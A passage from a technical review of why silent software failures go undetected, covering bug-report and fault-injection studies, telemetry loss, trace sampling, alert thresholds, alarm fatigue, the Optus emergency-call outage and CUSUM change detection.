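- ZooKeeper used the system clock to decide when a session had expired. If someone changed the clock, nodes could outlive their sessions by a long time. This was the bug that went undiscovered for six years.

A search for one type of coding mistake would not have found all four. Of the 109 silent failures that Lou and colleagues analyzed in depth, only 12% came from well-understood types of bug, such as memory errors and race conditions (where the result depends on the order of simultaneous operations). In 87% of cases, the documentation or configuration explicitly stated the promise that the software broke, and in 73% the developers already had at least one test that covered it.

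Timing makes these promises hard to check. About two-thirds of the failures broke a promise that was supposed to hold after the original operation finished. In 40% of all cases, the system kept the promise at first and broke it later. For example, the file system HDFS correctly placed copies of a block of data on different racks, so a check when the data was written would have passed. After some servers failed, all the copies ended up on the same rack.

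However, 74% of the failures were detectable from within a single component. Each ZooKeeper server, for instance, keeps its own list of live sessions. The information was usually there, but nobody had written a rule to compare it with anything, so Lou's group then built checkers that do.

### Shares counted from bug reports

To find out how common silent failures are, Lou and colleagues searched the issue trackers of nine distributed systems for resolved bugs above minor priority. They drew random samples and kept 747 tickets that described potential production failures. Of these, 268 were silent. The share ranged from 20% for the database MongoDB to 57% for the search engine Elasticsearch.

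The 39% they report overall is the average of the nine systems' shares, weighted equally. Pooling all the tickets gives 268 out of 747, or 36%. The pooled figure depends on how many tickets they read for each system, and they read more where silent failures were scarce, until they had a similar number of silent failures from each. This makes little difference here, since weighting each system by the number of production failures its tracker probably contains also gives about 36%.

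MongoDB's share may be low because its developers leave many internal checks switched on in the released version. When one of these checks fails, the database crashes, which turns a failure that would have been silent into a crash. Lou and colleagues suggest this explanation, but the evidence is thin because only one of the nine systems works this way.

Developers also treated silent failures as more serious than the rest. They gave one of the two highest priorities to 45% of the silent failures studied in depth, compared with 23% of all the failures sampled.

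Gazzola and colleagues found a higher share of silent failures, 44 out of 83, or 53%. Another 25 were crashes that the software did not handle, and the software itself reported the remaining 14. The 83 exclude the 30% of reports that the researchers blamed on poor testing, so they are not a sample of all failures in the field.

Yuan and colleagues found that 76% of their 198 failures printed an explicit error message related to the failure, while 24% did not. Three of their five systems, Cassandra, HBase and HDFS, also appear in the study by Lou and colleagues, where 79 of 186 failures (42%) were silent. The gap may reflect the different measures rather than a decline in the systems, because a related message in a log is a weaker requirement than a signal that somebody would recognize. The median failure in the older study, by Yuan and colleagues, printed 824 log messages in total.

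### Shares counted by injecting faults

Fault injection means deliberately causing faults to see which are detected. Its advantage over bug reports is that the researchers know about every fault, including those nobody would have noticed.

Cotroneo and colleagues planted 911 bugs in OpenStack, and 480 of them caused a failure. They could not rely on OpenStack's own messages to identify failures, so their test program checked the results independently between requests, for example by trying to log in to a new virtual machine. They then searched the logs for entries marked ERROR or CRITICAL, which OpenStack did not produce in a run without bugs. Warnings would have been of little use as an alarm because OpenStack produced many even when healthy. By this measure, only 41 of the 480 failures (8.5%) left no signal in the logs.

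Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?*, tested software written by AI coding agents. They had three models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, build systems of small cooperating services from the same 200 descriptions. They then ran the systems and injected 13 types of fault, such as killing a database, slowing down the network or shifting a clock. They planned 1,615 faults for each model's systems. A fault counted as visible only if the logs contained explicit evidence of that type of fault, such as a refused connection to the database.

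| Model | Systems that ran | Visible faults, out of all 1,615 | Visible faults, in systems that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 151 of 200 | 4.95% | 6.56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 154 of 200 | 6.32% | 8.28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 136 of 200 | 13.99% | 20.62% |

The last column better reflects what the logs contain, because a system that never ran could not log anything. Even in that column, about four-fifths or more of the faults left no explicit evidence.

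The systems wrote logs, but in one case a service with a wrong clock logged a normal series of requests, each with a success status code. Faults that produce their own error message were the easiest to find. When another service returned an error code, the logs showed it 27% of the time, compared with 1.3% for a shifted clock and 1.4% for an overloaded processor. These rates include the systems that never ran.

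In a separate test, Tao and colleagues removed the logging and similar code from human-written software and asked the agents to restore it. The agents were better at choosing where to record something than what to record. Even with examples from the same file, the best model scored 0.63 for placement and 0.40 for content on a scale from 0 to 1. Written guidance on logging, drawn from about 200 fixes by experienced engineers, raised the share of visible faults from 4.95% to 13.62% for GPT-5.5, but by less than three percentage points for the other two models.

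These results do not establish that agents write less observable software than people do, because Tao and colleagues did not inject the same faults into comparable systems written by people. OpenStack offers only a rough comparison. At least 439 of its 911 planted bugs, or 48%, left a serious log entry, far more than in the agents' systems. But that experiment counted any serious entry, whether or not it identified the fault. The planted bugs were also coding mistakes, often crude ones such as an empty value where the program expected an object, and these may be more likely than a slow network to raise an error.

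### Why the figures cannot be averaged

Here are the results side by side.

| Study | Cases counted | Missing signal | Share without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lou and colleagues | 747 reported failures in nine distributed systems | Any explicit error | 36% |
| Gazzola and colleagues | 83 reported failures in desktop and web applications | Anything the system or an ordinary user would notice | 53% |
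| Yuan and colleagues | 198 reported failures in five distributed systems | A related error message | 24% |
| Cotroneo and colleagues | 480 failures from planted bugs in OpenStack | A serious log entry | 8.5% |
| Tao and colleagues | 1,615 intended faults per model in agent-written systems | Log evidence of the specific fault | 86–95% |

An average of the last column would not describe any real population of failures. Even within one system, the share of silent failures depends on which signal is counted. In 55.8% of the 480 failures in the OpenStack experiment, OpenStack did not return an error before its resources were in a wrong state. In about 17%, it never returned an error, and in 8.5%, there was no serious log entry. Someone could reasonably call any of these the share of silent failures.

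The denominators also differ. Tao and colleagues counted faults, which do not always cause failures. In OpenStack, 431 of the 911 planted bugs caused no failure that the checks could detect. Some of the faults in the agents' systems were probably harmless too, such as a brief delay that no user would notice. Operators would also have metrics and health checks, which Tao and colleagues did not count and which could reveal many slow or dead services. Tao and colleagues also acknowledge that their rules may have missed indirect evidence in the logs. Their 86–95% is therefore not the share of failures that monitoring would miss.

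Gazzola and colleagues' figure is probably too high for a different reason. They discarded reports that contained only a memory dump and a stack trace, which a program produces when it crashes. This made sense for their purpose because such reports contain little information about what the user was doing, but it removed failures that were certainly not silent. If 50 of the discarded reports would otherwise have been added to the 83, the silent share would have been 33% instead of 53%. The actual number is unknown.

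All three studies of bug reports also have the survival bias described earlier, since they contain only failures that somebody noticed. Let s be the true share of failures that are silent, and let r be the chance that a silent failure leads to a bug report, divided by the same chance for a failure with an explicit error. The silent share among the reports is then

s × r / (s × r + 1 − s)

If silent and explicit failures are equally likely to lead to a report, r is 1 and the share among reports equals the true share. Otherwise, the 36% from Lou and colleagues could correspond to very different true shares, depending on r.

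| Silent failures lead to a report | True silent share |
|---|---|
| Twice as often as explicit ones | 22% |
| Equally often | 36% |
| Half as often | 53% |
| A tenth as often | 85% |

The value of r is probably below 1, since a user has to happen to notice a side effect of a silent failure before reporting it. But explicit failures go unreported too. Software often restarts by itself after a crash, and a user who gets a clear error message may work around the problem without reporting it. As with q in the previous section, the value of r has to come from another source.

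A count of bug reports also includes each bug only once, however many failures it caused, and silent bugs often have more time to cause failures before anyone reports them. The share of failures that are silent may therefore be higher than the share of reports that describe silent bugs, even if developers eventually hear about every bug.

Fault injection avoids only some of this bias. Cotroneo and colleagues chose which types of bug to plant by studying 113 critical problems that OpenStack's users and developers had reported, so types that nobody notices are probably missing from the experiment. Their checks covered 13 kinds of result, such as whether a disk was attached or a network was active. A planted bug that damaged anything else without causing an error would have counted as harmless.

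## What metrics, logs and traces fail to record

A failure can change something observable and still leave no record of the change. Large systems emit more data than their operators can practically keep, so operators aggregate some of it, discard some and delete the rest after a while. This loss lowers P(recorded | observable), the second factor in the four-stage product, and no later analysis can make up for it.

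### What each form of telemetry leaves out

A metric keeps totals and drops the individual requests. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a counter labeled by page and by whether the request succeeded.

| Page | Succeeded | Count |
|---|---|---|
| /home | Yes | 130 |
| /home | No | 2 |
| /cart | Yes | 50 |
| /cart | No | 1 |

The counter shows that one request to the cart failed, but not which customer made it. Adding a customer label would fix this, but the software has to track every combination of label values separately. The number of combinations, called the cardinality, multiplies with each new label. Two pages and two results make four combinations, and adding a label for 1,000 customers could make 4,000.

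By default, OpenTelemetry's software tracks at most 2,000 combinations of label values per metric. It adds measurements for any further combinations to a single overflow count. According to OpenTelemetry, this preserves the measurements but drops their labels. The total number of errors is still correct, but if a bug breaks the shopping cart for one customer in the overflow, that customer's errors are counted together with those of every other customer there.

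The documentation for Prometheus, a widely used system for storing metrics, recommends keeping the cardinality of most metrics, meaning the number of distinct combinations of label values, below 10. Cloudflare, which runs Prometheus at large scale, also warns against labels whose values come from outside, such as the path of a web request, because anyone could create a huge number of combinations by sending random paths. This advice is sensible because it keeps the monitoring system running, but it leaves out details such as the user's ID or the exact path, which often distinguish the failing requests from the rest.

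A log records a detail only if a programmer wrote code to record it. Log entries from different services are also hard to match unless each carries an identifier for its request. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) notes that adding one to every entry takes extensive changes to the source code, and may be infeasible if part of the system is closed-source. Without identifiers, an engineer who finds ten confirmed writes in a client's log and nine in the server's may know that a write is missing but not which one.

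Traces connect the steps of a request, but developers usually have to modify each service to produce them. According to *FC-ADL* (2025), traces mostly reveal problems that change the chain of calls or slow it down. Two services that never call each other can still interfere by competing for resources on the same machine, and a trace-based method may identify the wrong one as the cause. A wrong value may change neither the chain of calls nor its timing. A trace of the order for black shoes would reveal the mistake only if its spans recorded both the item clicked and the item added.

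### Cost, retention and privacy

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Mint* that a large e-commerce system at Alibaba generated about 18.6 to 20.5 pebibytes of traces a day, where a pebibyte is roughly 1.1 million gigabytes. The five services with the most trace data averaged 7,639 GB a day. At that volume and the study's price of $0.50 per gigabyte per month, each day of traces kept adds about $3,800 to the monthly storage bill. Keeping 30 days of traces would cost about $115,000 a month, and keeping a year would cost about $1.4 million a month.

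Operators delete records after a retention period, so the records of how a failure began still exist only if someone notices the failure within that period. If the retention period is 30 days and the first complaint comes 60 days after the failure began, engineers can see that the failure is happening now, but not when it started or whom it affected in the first 30 days. This affects silent failures most because they tend to take the longest to notice.

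Privacy rules also limit the detail that operators can keep. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, allows organizations to keep identifiable personal data only for as long as their purpose requires. *FC-ADL* notes that concerns about privacy and ownership can make tracing impossible. A customer's city and ZIP code are part of a home address, so an operator may have good reason to delete both, even though comparing them would reveal a wrong ZIP code.

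### Sampling before a request and after it

Most operators of large systems also keep only a sample of their traces. In head sampling, the software decides at the start of a request whether to trace it, and every service that handles the request follows that decision. This keeps overhead low because the services generate no trace data for untraced requests. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports that Jaeger, a popular tracing tool, samples 0.1% of requests by default and that some production systems sample as few as 0.001%.

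If the software samples a share s of requests at random, it misses any one affected request with probability 1 − s. It misses all of n affected requests with probability (1 − s)^n, so

P(at least one affected trace) = 1 − (1 − s)^n

| Affected requests | 1% sampling | 0.1% sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

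If tracing software randomly keeps a fraction s of traces, a failure must affect about 3/s requests to have a 95% chance of appearing in at least one kept trace. Ten errors within one request count only once, because the software keeps or drops each trace as a whole.

OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* notes that in a busy system, a sample of 1% or less can represent the other 99% very accurately. This is true of common behavior, but such a sample can easily miss rare failures. If a bug affects ten requests out of a million, a 1% sample will contain about 10,000 traces, enough to show typical response times accurately, but there is a 90% chance that it includes none of the ten.

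Tail sampling decides whether to keep a trace after the request has finished, so the operator can keep every trace that contains an error or took too long, and only a small share of the others. But the services must generate and send all the trace data before the sampler can discard most of it. Zhang and colleagues calculate that this takes 100 times the collection capacity of 1% head sampling, and in one of their tests it halved the number of requests the application could handle. *Estimation from Partially Sampled Distributed Traces* (2021) adds that all parts of a trace must reach the same collecting machine, so adding or removing machines can leave some traces incomplete. According to OpenTelemetry, an overloaded tail sampler may also have to fall back on a simpler method. An operator could then lose the best records during a surge in traffic, when they might be most useful.

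### Why the stored traces overrepresent obvious failures

A sampling rule that keeps slow traces and traces with errors selects the failures that already have a signal. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 failed requests, 360 are silent, the same share as in the bug reports that Lou and colleagues studied. The silent ones run at normal speed, and the other 640 all contain an error. A tail sampler that keeps every error and 1% of the rest would store all 640 explicit failures and about four silent ones. Even if an engineer recognized all four, she would conclude from the stored failures that fewer than 1% were silent. She probably wouldn't recognize them, since they would be stored among thousands of healthy traces that look the same.

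More elaborate samplers can have the same bias. *UniSage* (2025) analyzes all the telemetry before sampling it, but scores logs by rates of errors and warnings, and traces mainly by how long each operation took. Operators can write other rules. Zhang and colleagues mention tail samplers that look for uncommon attributes or rarely used code, and OpenTelemetry suggests keeping more traces from newly deployed services. Such rules could preserve the record of a silent failure that happens in unusual circumstances, as Kafka's false success did.

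Zhang and colleagues propose Hindsight, a system for keeping traces of problem requests with less overhead. Each machine holds its trace data in local memory and sends it to storage only if a trigger, such as an error code or a slow response, marks the request as a problem. The researchers consider it reasonable to hold tens of seconds of data because most triggers fire quickly. The method is designed for problems whose symptoms a program can detect soon after the request, so if a customer notices a wrong result the next day, the data will be gone.

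Engineers at Alibaba often needed traces that nobody had marked as interesting. Over 30 days, about 27% of their trace queries failed because the sampler had not kept the trace, even though they used head and tail sampling together. On March 25, 2024, for example, analysts needed particular requests from four days earlier that nobody could have identified in advance. The 27% is a share of queries, so it does not give the share of failures that went unrecorded.

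Mint, the system that Huang, Chen and colleagues built in response, splits each trace into a pattern that many traces share and the parameters that vary. It keeps every pattern but only the parameters of sampled traces, which cut storage to an average of 2.7% of the original volume. This helps with a request that took an unusual route, but it may not help with one that carried a wrong value. The pattern might record that a service added an item to a cart, for example, but the item's number may have been discarded.

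### When there is no record

An empty chart can mean that nothing happened or that nothing was being measured. According to AWS's guide *Configuring how CloudWatch alarms treat missing data*, operators can set an alarm in Amazon's cloud service to treat a missing data point as good, bad or missing, or to ignore it. The right choice depends on the metric. A gap in a metric that normally reports continuously may indicate trouble. But the database DynamoDB reports its count of throttled requests only when there are some, so AWS recommends treating gaps in that metric as good. AWS also warns that reporting can stop while the machine is healthy.

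A gap in the data is less reassuring when failures tend to stop the recording too. Suppose a counter reports only errors, and the system has errors in 5% of hours. If the recording is down 2% of the time for unrelated reasons, the chance that an hour without data contained errors is about 0.1%. If the fault behind the errors also stops the recording half the time, as a crash or a network problem might, the chance is 2.6%.

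*The Zen of Prometheus*, a collection of advice for operators, recommends reporting a zero for any metric known in advance, even before anything has happened, to avoid broken dashboards and misfiring alerts. An explicit zero shows that the counter is running, so a gap becomes suspicious. But the service can still be failing when the counter reads zero, as an error counter would have during Kafka's false success.

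### Why Microsoft's monitors missed incidents

*Detection Is Better Than Cure* (Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues, 2023), the largest published study of missed detections, suggests that missing telemetry is a smaller problem than missing rules. The study examined incidents from 2022 at more than 300 Microsoft services. It counted an incident as "miss-detected" if no monitor reported its early symptoms, so the term includes incidents that monitors caught late.

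To find the causes, they collected 973 monitoring-related repair items, which are tasks that engineers take on after an incident. They labeled 200 by hand, had GPT-3.5 label the rest, and checked 400 of its labels themselves. From the 600 items they had labeled or checked, they dropped 21 that were too vague, leaving 579.

| What the repair addressed | Share of repair items | Share of these incidents that led to outages |
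|---|---|---|
| No monitor, although the data existed | 40% | 26% |
| Missing or unsuitable data | 18% | 20% |
| Wrong alerting logic, such as a threshold set too high | 13% | 41% |
| A monitor that covered too little | 10% | 35% |
| A wrongly configured monitor | 6% | 27% |
| Poor documentation | 6% | 43% |
| Not a monitoring problem | 6% | – |

Of the four stages, the record accounted for 18% of the repairs and the monitor that should have flagged the failure accounted for 69%. The 18% may be too low. Ganatra and colleagues classified each repair by its main action, even when engineers added both a new alert and the data it needed, so some missing data was probably counted as a missing monitor. They also included only completed repairs, and teams may put off adding new data because it often requires substantial code changes.

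Nearly half of the new monitors checked behavior specific to one service, which a general health check would not cover. In many cases, a monitor reported a minor incident before the outage, but the on-call engineer had no documentation explaining the alert and did not resolve the incident.

Customer-reported incidents took on average about 10.7 times as long to detect as monitor-reported ones, and about 3.75 times as long to resolve. About one in ten took more than 46 times as long to detect as the average monitor-reported incident. The incidents left for customers to find may be the hardest to detect by any means, so a new monitor would not necessarily make detection ten times faster. Still, delays were longest where monitors or data were missing, which fits the idea that better monitoring would shorten them.

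Besides adding monitors and data, engineers corrected thresholds, shortened the time windows for alerts and wrote troubleshooting guides. Ganatra and colleagues also want teams to learn from each other's incidents. One service lost its database connection and no monitor detected it, so its engineers added a check for failed connections. Later a second service, which shared over 40% of the first one's dependencies, had database timeouts that no monitor detected either. A tool that compared the two services could have suggested the check before the timeouts. *X-lifecycle Learning for Cloud Incident Management using LLMs* (2024) describes developers at Microsoft creating monitors by trial and error and "tribal knowledge", so such a tool could help there.

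### Who finds incidents first

Three studies of Microsoft's own incident records give the share that monitors found.

| Incidents | Share found by monitors |
|---|---|
| More than 300 cloud services, 2022 | 96.7% |
| Generative AI services, June 2020 to February 2024 | 61.7% |
| Other cloud services, same period | 86.3% |
| High-severity incidents in running AI models, April to June 2025 | 74% |

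The first figure, from Ganatra and colleagues, partly reflects how many incidents monitors open. Some services had monitors that kept opening low-priority incidents that nobody investigated, and each of these incidents raises the monitors' share.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that people such as customers and engineers reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other services. Yan and colleagues point out that almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and that many of their monitors were adapted from ones built for other kinds of service. Some of the gap may therefore have closed since early 2024. Another part may be harder to close, because in 14.5% of the serious AI incidents they studied in depth, the service returned invalid output without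 an error, and users were often the ones who noticed.

The most recent figure comes from *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), in which automated alerts came before any customer report in 115 of 156 high-severity incidents. Reasons for slow detection included endpoints with little traffic and thresholds that tolerated too many errors. The study lists an HTTP error code for every incident, so the other 41 were not silent failures in the usual sense. The codes also suggest that the study includes few cases, if any, in which a model returned a wrong answer with a success code.

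Operators' records and users' reports can also cover different failures. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) compared the failures GitHub and AWS announced with those users reported to an outage-tracking site, and found little overlap. Even of four major issues AWS announced, only two matched user reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) argues that no single organization can see every sign of harm from AI systems, so detection has to draw on several organizations.

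These counts have the same survival bias as the bug reports, so none of the percentages measures detection coverage. If there had been another 50 incidents that neither monitors nor customers noticed, beyond Ranganathan and colleagues' 156, the monitors' share would have been 56% instead of 74%.

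## How thresholds, false alarms and delay limit detection

A failure can leave a signal in the records and still go undetected, because the monitor has to distinguish that signal from ordinary variation and someone needs time to investigate the alarm. Operators can make a monitor more sensitive, but it will then raise more false alarms, and investigating those leaves less time for the real ones.

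### Small defects in large averages

Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a day, and 1% of them normally end in an error. If the errors are independent, the daily count averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 31. A common rule raises an alarm when a count is more than three standard deviations, or three sigma, above its average. Here the rule raises an alarm at 1,095 errors or more, which happens by chance about once every two years.

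A defect might raise the error rate by five percentage points in 1% of the traffic, such as requests from customers who use an old version of an app.

| | All requests | Affected segment |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Normal errors a day | 1,000 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 31 | 3.1 |
| Extra errors from the defect | 50 | 50 |
| Size of the change | 1.6 sigma | 16 sigma |

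An alarm on the total goes off on about 8% of days, so operators would wait 12 days for it on average. An alarm on the segment would almost certainly go off on the first day. In general, if a defect affects a share w of the traffic, the change in the total, measured in sigmas, is about √w times the change in the affected segment.

Dilution contributed to a fatal outage in Australia. Shortly after midnight on September 18, 2025, engineers began upgrading a firewall for the phone company Optus, and the work blocked emergency calls in several states. According to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post on the independent review led by Kerry Schott, about 75% of emergency calls from the affected areas failed over almost 14 hours. Ordinary calls took another route and went through.

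Australia's Department of Infrastructure later released a draft statement in which Optus told officials that national call volumes "did not raise any red flags". Telstra, which runs the emergency call service, also saw no discernible drop in calls from Optus, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. The Schott review found that Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which could not reveal a regional failure. Optus has since begun monitoring call volumes and failure rates state by state.

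### The cost of watching every segment

Operators rarely know in advance which segment will break, so they have to watch many. If they divide the same traffic in ten ways, such as by country, device and app version, with 100 equal segments in each, they have 1,000 segments of 1,000 requests a day. Under a normal distribution, each segment has a 0.135% chance of exceeding three sigma on a healthy day, which would produce an average of 1.35 false alarms a day. The actual average is about 3.3, because small counts are skewed and reach high values more often than a normal distribution predicts.

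If the operators raise the threshold from 20 errors per segment to 29, the 1,000 segments together will produce less than one false alarm every three years. The defective segment averages 60 errors a day and would still trigger the alarm. But a milder defect that raised a segment's average from 10 to 20 errors a day would reach the higher threshold on only about 3% of days, compared with about half of days for the lower one.

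Segmenting helps only if the defect is concentrated in a segment operators can identify from their records. If the 50 extra errors were spread evenly over all requests, each segment would change by only 0.16 sigma, and the defect would be easier to detect in the total.

It also matters whether monitoring counts affected requests or affected users. In August 2025, a routing bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, an AI model, to the wrong type of server. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that this affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and, after an unrelated change to load balancing, 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used the coding tool Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so the bug affected some users much more than average.

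Comparing groups of servers might have exposed the bug sooner, but only if the quality measure reflected the damage. Anthropic found that its evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The early complaints were also hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that affected different parts of the traffic at different times and together looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. After the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop caused by an instruction to keep answers short. A drop that size is easily lost in noise. If a model passes about half of 500 independent tasks, the difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of 3.2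 percentage points even when nothing has changed. Using the same tasks in both runs reduces the noise, and using more tasks reduces it further but costs more.

### Rare failures and the base rate

Suppose an AI service produces a million outputs a day, of which one in 10,000 is a failure. A monitor that detects 90% of failures and has a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag 90 of the 100 failures, but also 9,999 healthy outputs. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real failures, would be 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%.

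If π is the share of outputs that fail, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

When π is small, f has to be small too, because f applies to nearly all outputs. Even perfect detection would raise precision only to 1.0%.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied this argument to monitors that look for computer break-ins. He imagined a small site with a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If the monitor detected every intrusion record and had a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, only about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% would be. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate, rather than the detection rate, limits how useful such a monitor can be. He assumed these figures, but his conclusion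 holds for any sufficiently rare event.

### When reviewers cannot check every alarm

When reviewers have time to check only some alarms, precision determines how many failures they find. If they check 500 alarms a day, chosen at random, and 0.9% of alarms are real failures, they will confirm about 4.5 of the 100 failures, assuming they recognize every failure they see. So although the monitor detects 90% of failures, at most 4.5% get a response.

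The table gives the result for lower false-alarm rates, if the monitor could still detect 90% of failures.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Precision | Failures confirmed with 500 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 4.5 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% | 41 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% | 90 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% | 90 |

Below a false-alarm rate of about 0.04%, the reviewers can check every alarm, so further improvement saves them time but finds no more failures.

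Operators usually can't lower the false-alarm rate without detecting fewer failures, but lowering it can still be worthwhile. Suppose the monitor gives each output a score, and the scores of healthy and failing outputs follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means 3.6 apart. A threshold of 2.33 produces the original 1% false-alarm rate and 90% detection rate. If the reviewers instead check the 500 outputs with the highest scores, they find about 61 failures. This is equivalent to raising the threshold to 3.33, which lowers the detection rate from 90% to 61% but increases the number of confirmed failures more than tenfold.

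Ranking works only if the score contains more information than the yes-or-no flag. Ranking also keeps reviewers from seeing low-scoring outputs. In this example, 39 failures a day go unreviewed, and if one kind of failure always scores low, the reviewers may never learn that it exists. They could reserve 50 reviews a day for randomly chosen outputs, but with one failure in 10,000 outputs, they would find a failure this way only about once every 200 days.

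### Alert fatigue

The discussion so far has assumed that reviewers give every alarm the same attention. Axelsson believed that low precision would quickly "teach" a security officer to ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate. He also mentioned old security advice that the time to get past an electronic alarm is during the day, when staff are used to false alarms.

Most figures on false alarms come from hospitals, and they vary widely. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, and earlier findings that over 80% of alarms require no action. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites studies in which 86% to 99.5% of alarms were false. By contrast, *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management*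 cites a study with 950 to 987 alarms per patient per day, of which 15.3% were false.

Some of the disagreement is probably about definitions. An alarm for low oxygen is valid if the patient's oxygen is low, but it needs no action if the level recovers within seconds. Software operators face the same ambiguity with a brief rise in errors that ends before anyone looks.

These figures measure how many alarms nurses receive, not how many real alarms they miss, which is harder to count. There is some evidence of harm. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* also cites research in which nurses ignored alarms or inappropriately switched them off. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites 566 alarm-related deaths reported by the US Food and Drug Administration, but these deaths did not necessarily involve a nurse ignoring an alarm.

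A heavy alarm load doesn't always lead to missed emergencies. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* describes earlier work in a neonatal unit where an alarm repeated if the baby's condition had not improved within 45 seconds and the nurse had not silenced or paused it. Alarms seldom repeated, and the researchers concluded that safe monitoring was challenging but feasible.

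In the Optus outage, people dismissed real alarms. The Schott review found that both a Nokia alert and an Optus alert had gone off during the upgrade. Nokia, the contractor doing the work, assumed that its alert was a false alarm caused by the upgrade. Optus engineers opened an incident and asked Nokia whether the two were related, but nobody investigated further. Newell, in *Optus triple-0 failure*, quotes the review's finding that the companies took about 13 hours to learn of the problem. Of 605 customers whose emergency calls failed at first, only 105 eventually got through, and the outage was linked to two deaths. ACMA (2026), the Australian communications regulator, has taken Optus to court, alleging that it breached two legal obligations on 1,005 occasions.

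The review called it "astounding" that engineers could overlook alerts because of upgrade work that might have caused the problem. Surfing Complexity objects that alerts are often ambiguous and that the review did not examine how the decision looked at the time. Both points have some force. If an alert goes off during most harmless upgrades, it is weak evidence that this upgrade has gone wrong. But weak evidence can still justify a check. Investigating an alarm is worthwhile if

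precision > cost of investigating / cost of missing a real failure

For an emergency phone line, the right-hand side is very small, so a test call may be worthwhile even if 99 out of 100 alerts are false.

### How long detection takes

A monitor that counts errors once a day can't raise an alarm until the day is over. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from the statistician E. S. Page that updates after every request. Let p₀(x) be the probability of observation x in normal operation and p₁(x) its probability after the failure begins. CUSUM keeps a running score:

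Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + ln(p₁(xₙ) / p₀(xₙ)))

It raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h.

Suppose the error rate rises from 1% to 2%. Each error adds ln(0.02/0.01), or 0.693, to the score, and each success subtracts 0.010, so about 68 successes cancel one error. The score keeps falling back to zero at the normal rate because there are about 99 successes for each error, but it climbs at the higher rate because there are only 49.

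The average climb per request after the failure begins is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D, which measures how much evidence each observation provides that the distribution has changed:

D = sum over x of p₁(x) × ln(p₁(x) / p₀(x))

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, studied how quickly any rule can react. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, explain, he judged a rule by its average delay in the worst case. For CUSUM, the worst case is a failure that begins when the score is at zero. If γ is the average number of requests between false alarms, then for large γ the shortest possible delay is approximately

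delay ≈ ln γ / D

To average γ requests between false alarms, the monitor has to gather about ln γ of evidence before it raises an alarm. Each request after a failure supplies D on average, so detection takes at least about ln γ / D requests. CUSUM reaches this limit as γ grows. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) cites a stronger result, that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's standard for every fixed γ.

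The table gives the delay with one false alarm per million requests.

| Rise in error rate | D | Delay from Lorden's formula | Delay with CUSUM tuned to this false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 0.0039 | 3,500 requests | 1,800 requests |
| 1% to 1.5% | 0.0011 | 12,600 requests | 5,400 requests |
| 1% to 1.1% | 0.000049 | 282,000 requests | 61,000 requests |

The two delays differ because the formula is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. A threshold of h = ln γ guarantees an average of at least a million requests between false alarms, and it produces roughly the delays in the third column. But each request carries so little evidence that false alarms would be much rarer than this guarantee requires. Operators can therefore lower the threshold until they get one false alarm per million requests on average, which produces the delays in the last column.

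By either measure, small changes take far longer to detect. At 100,000 requests a day, tuned CUSUM detects the rise to 2% in about 26 minutes and the rise to 1.1% in about 15 hours. Reducing false alarms adds much less delay, because the delay grows only logarithmically as they become rarer. For the rise to 2%, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 590 requests to the delay.

CUSUM also detects the diluted defect from the start of this section sooner. With one false alarm per million requests, it would detect the defect in the total after about 148,000 requests, or a day and a half, compared with 12 days for the three-sigma rule. However, a false alarm would come every ten days instead of every two years.

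The operators could also run a separate CUSUM on each of the 1,000 segments. Each segment would need a higher threshold to keep the overall number of false alarms the same, but the operators would detect the defect after only about 200 requests in its segment, or 20,000 requests in total, which would take about five hours. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) reviews methods for monitoring many streams of data.

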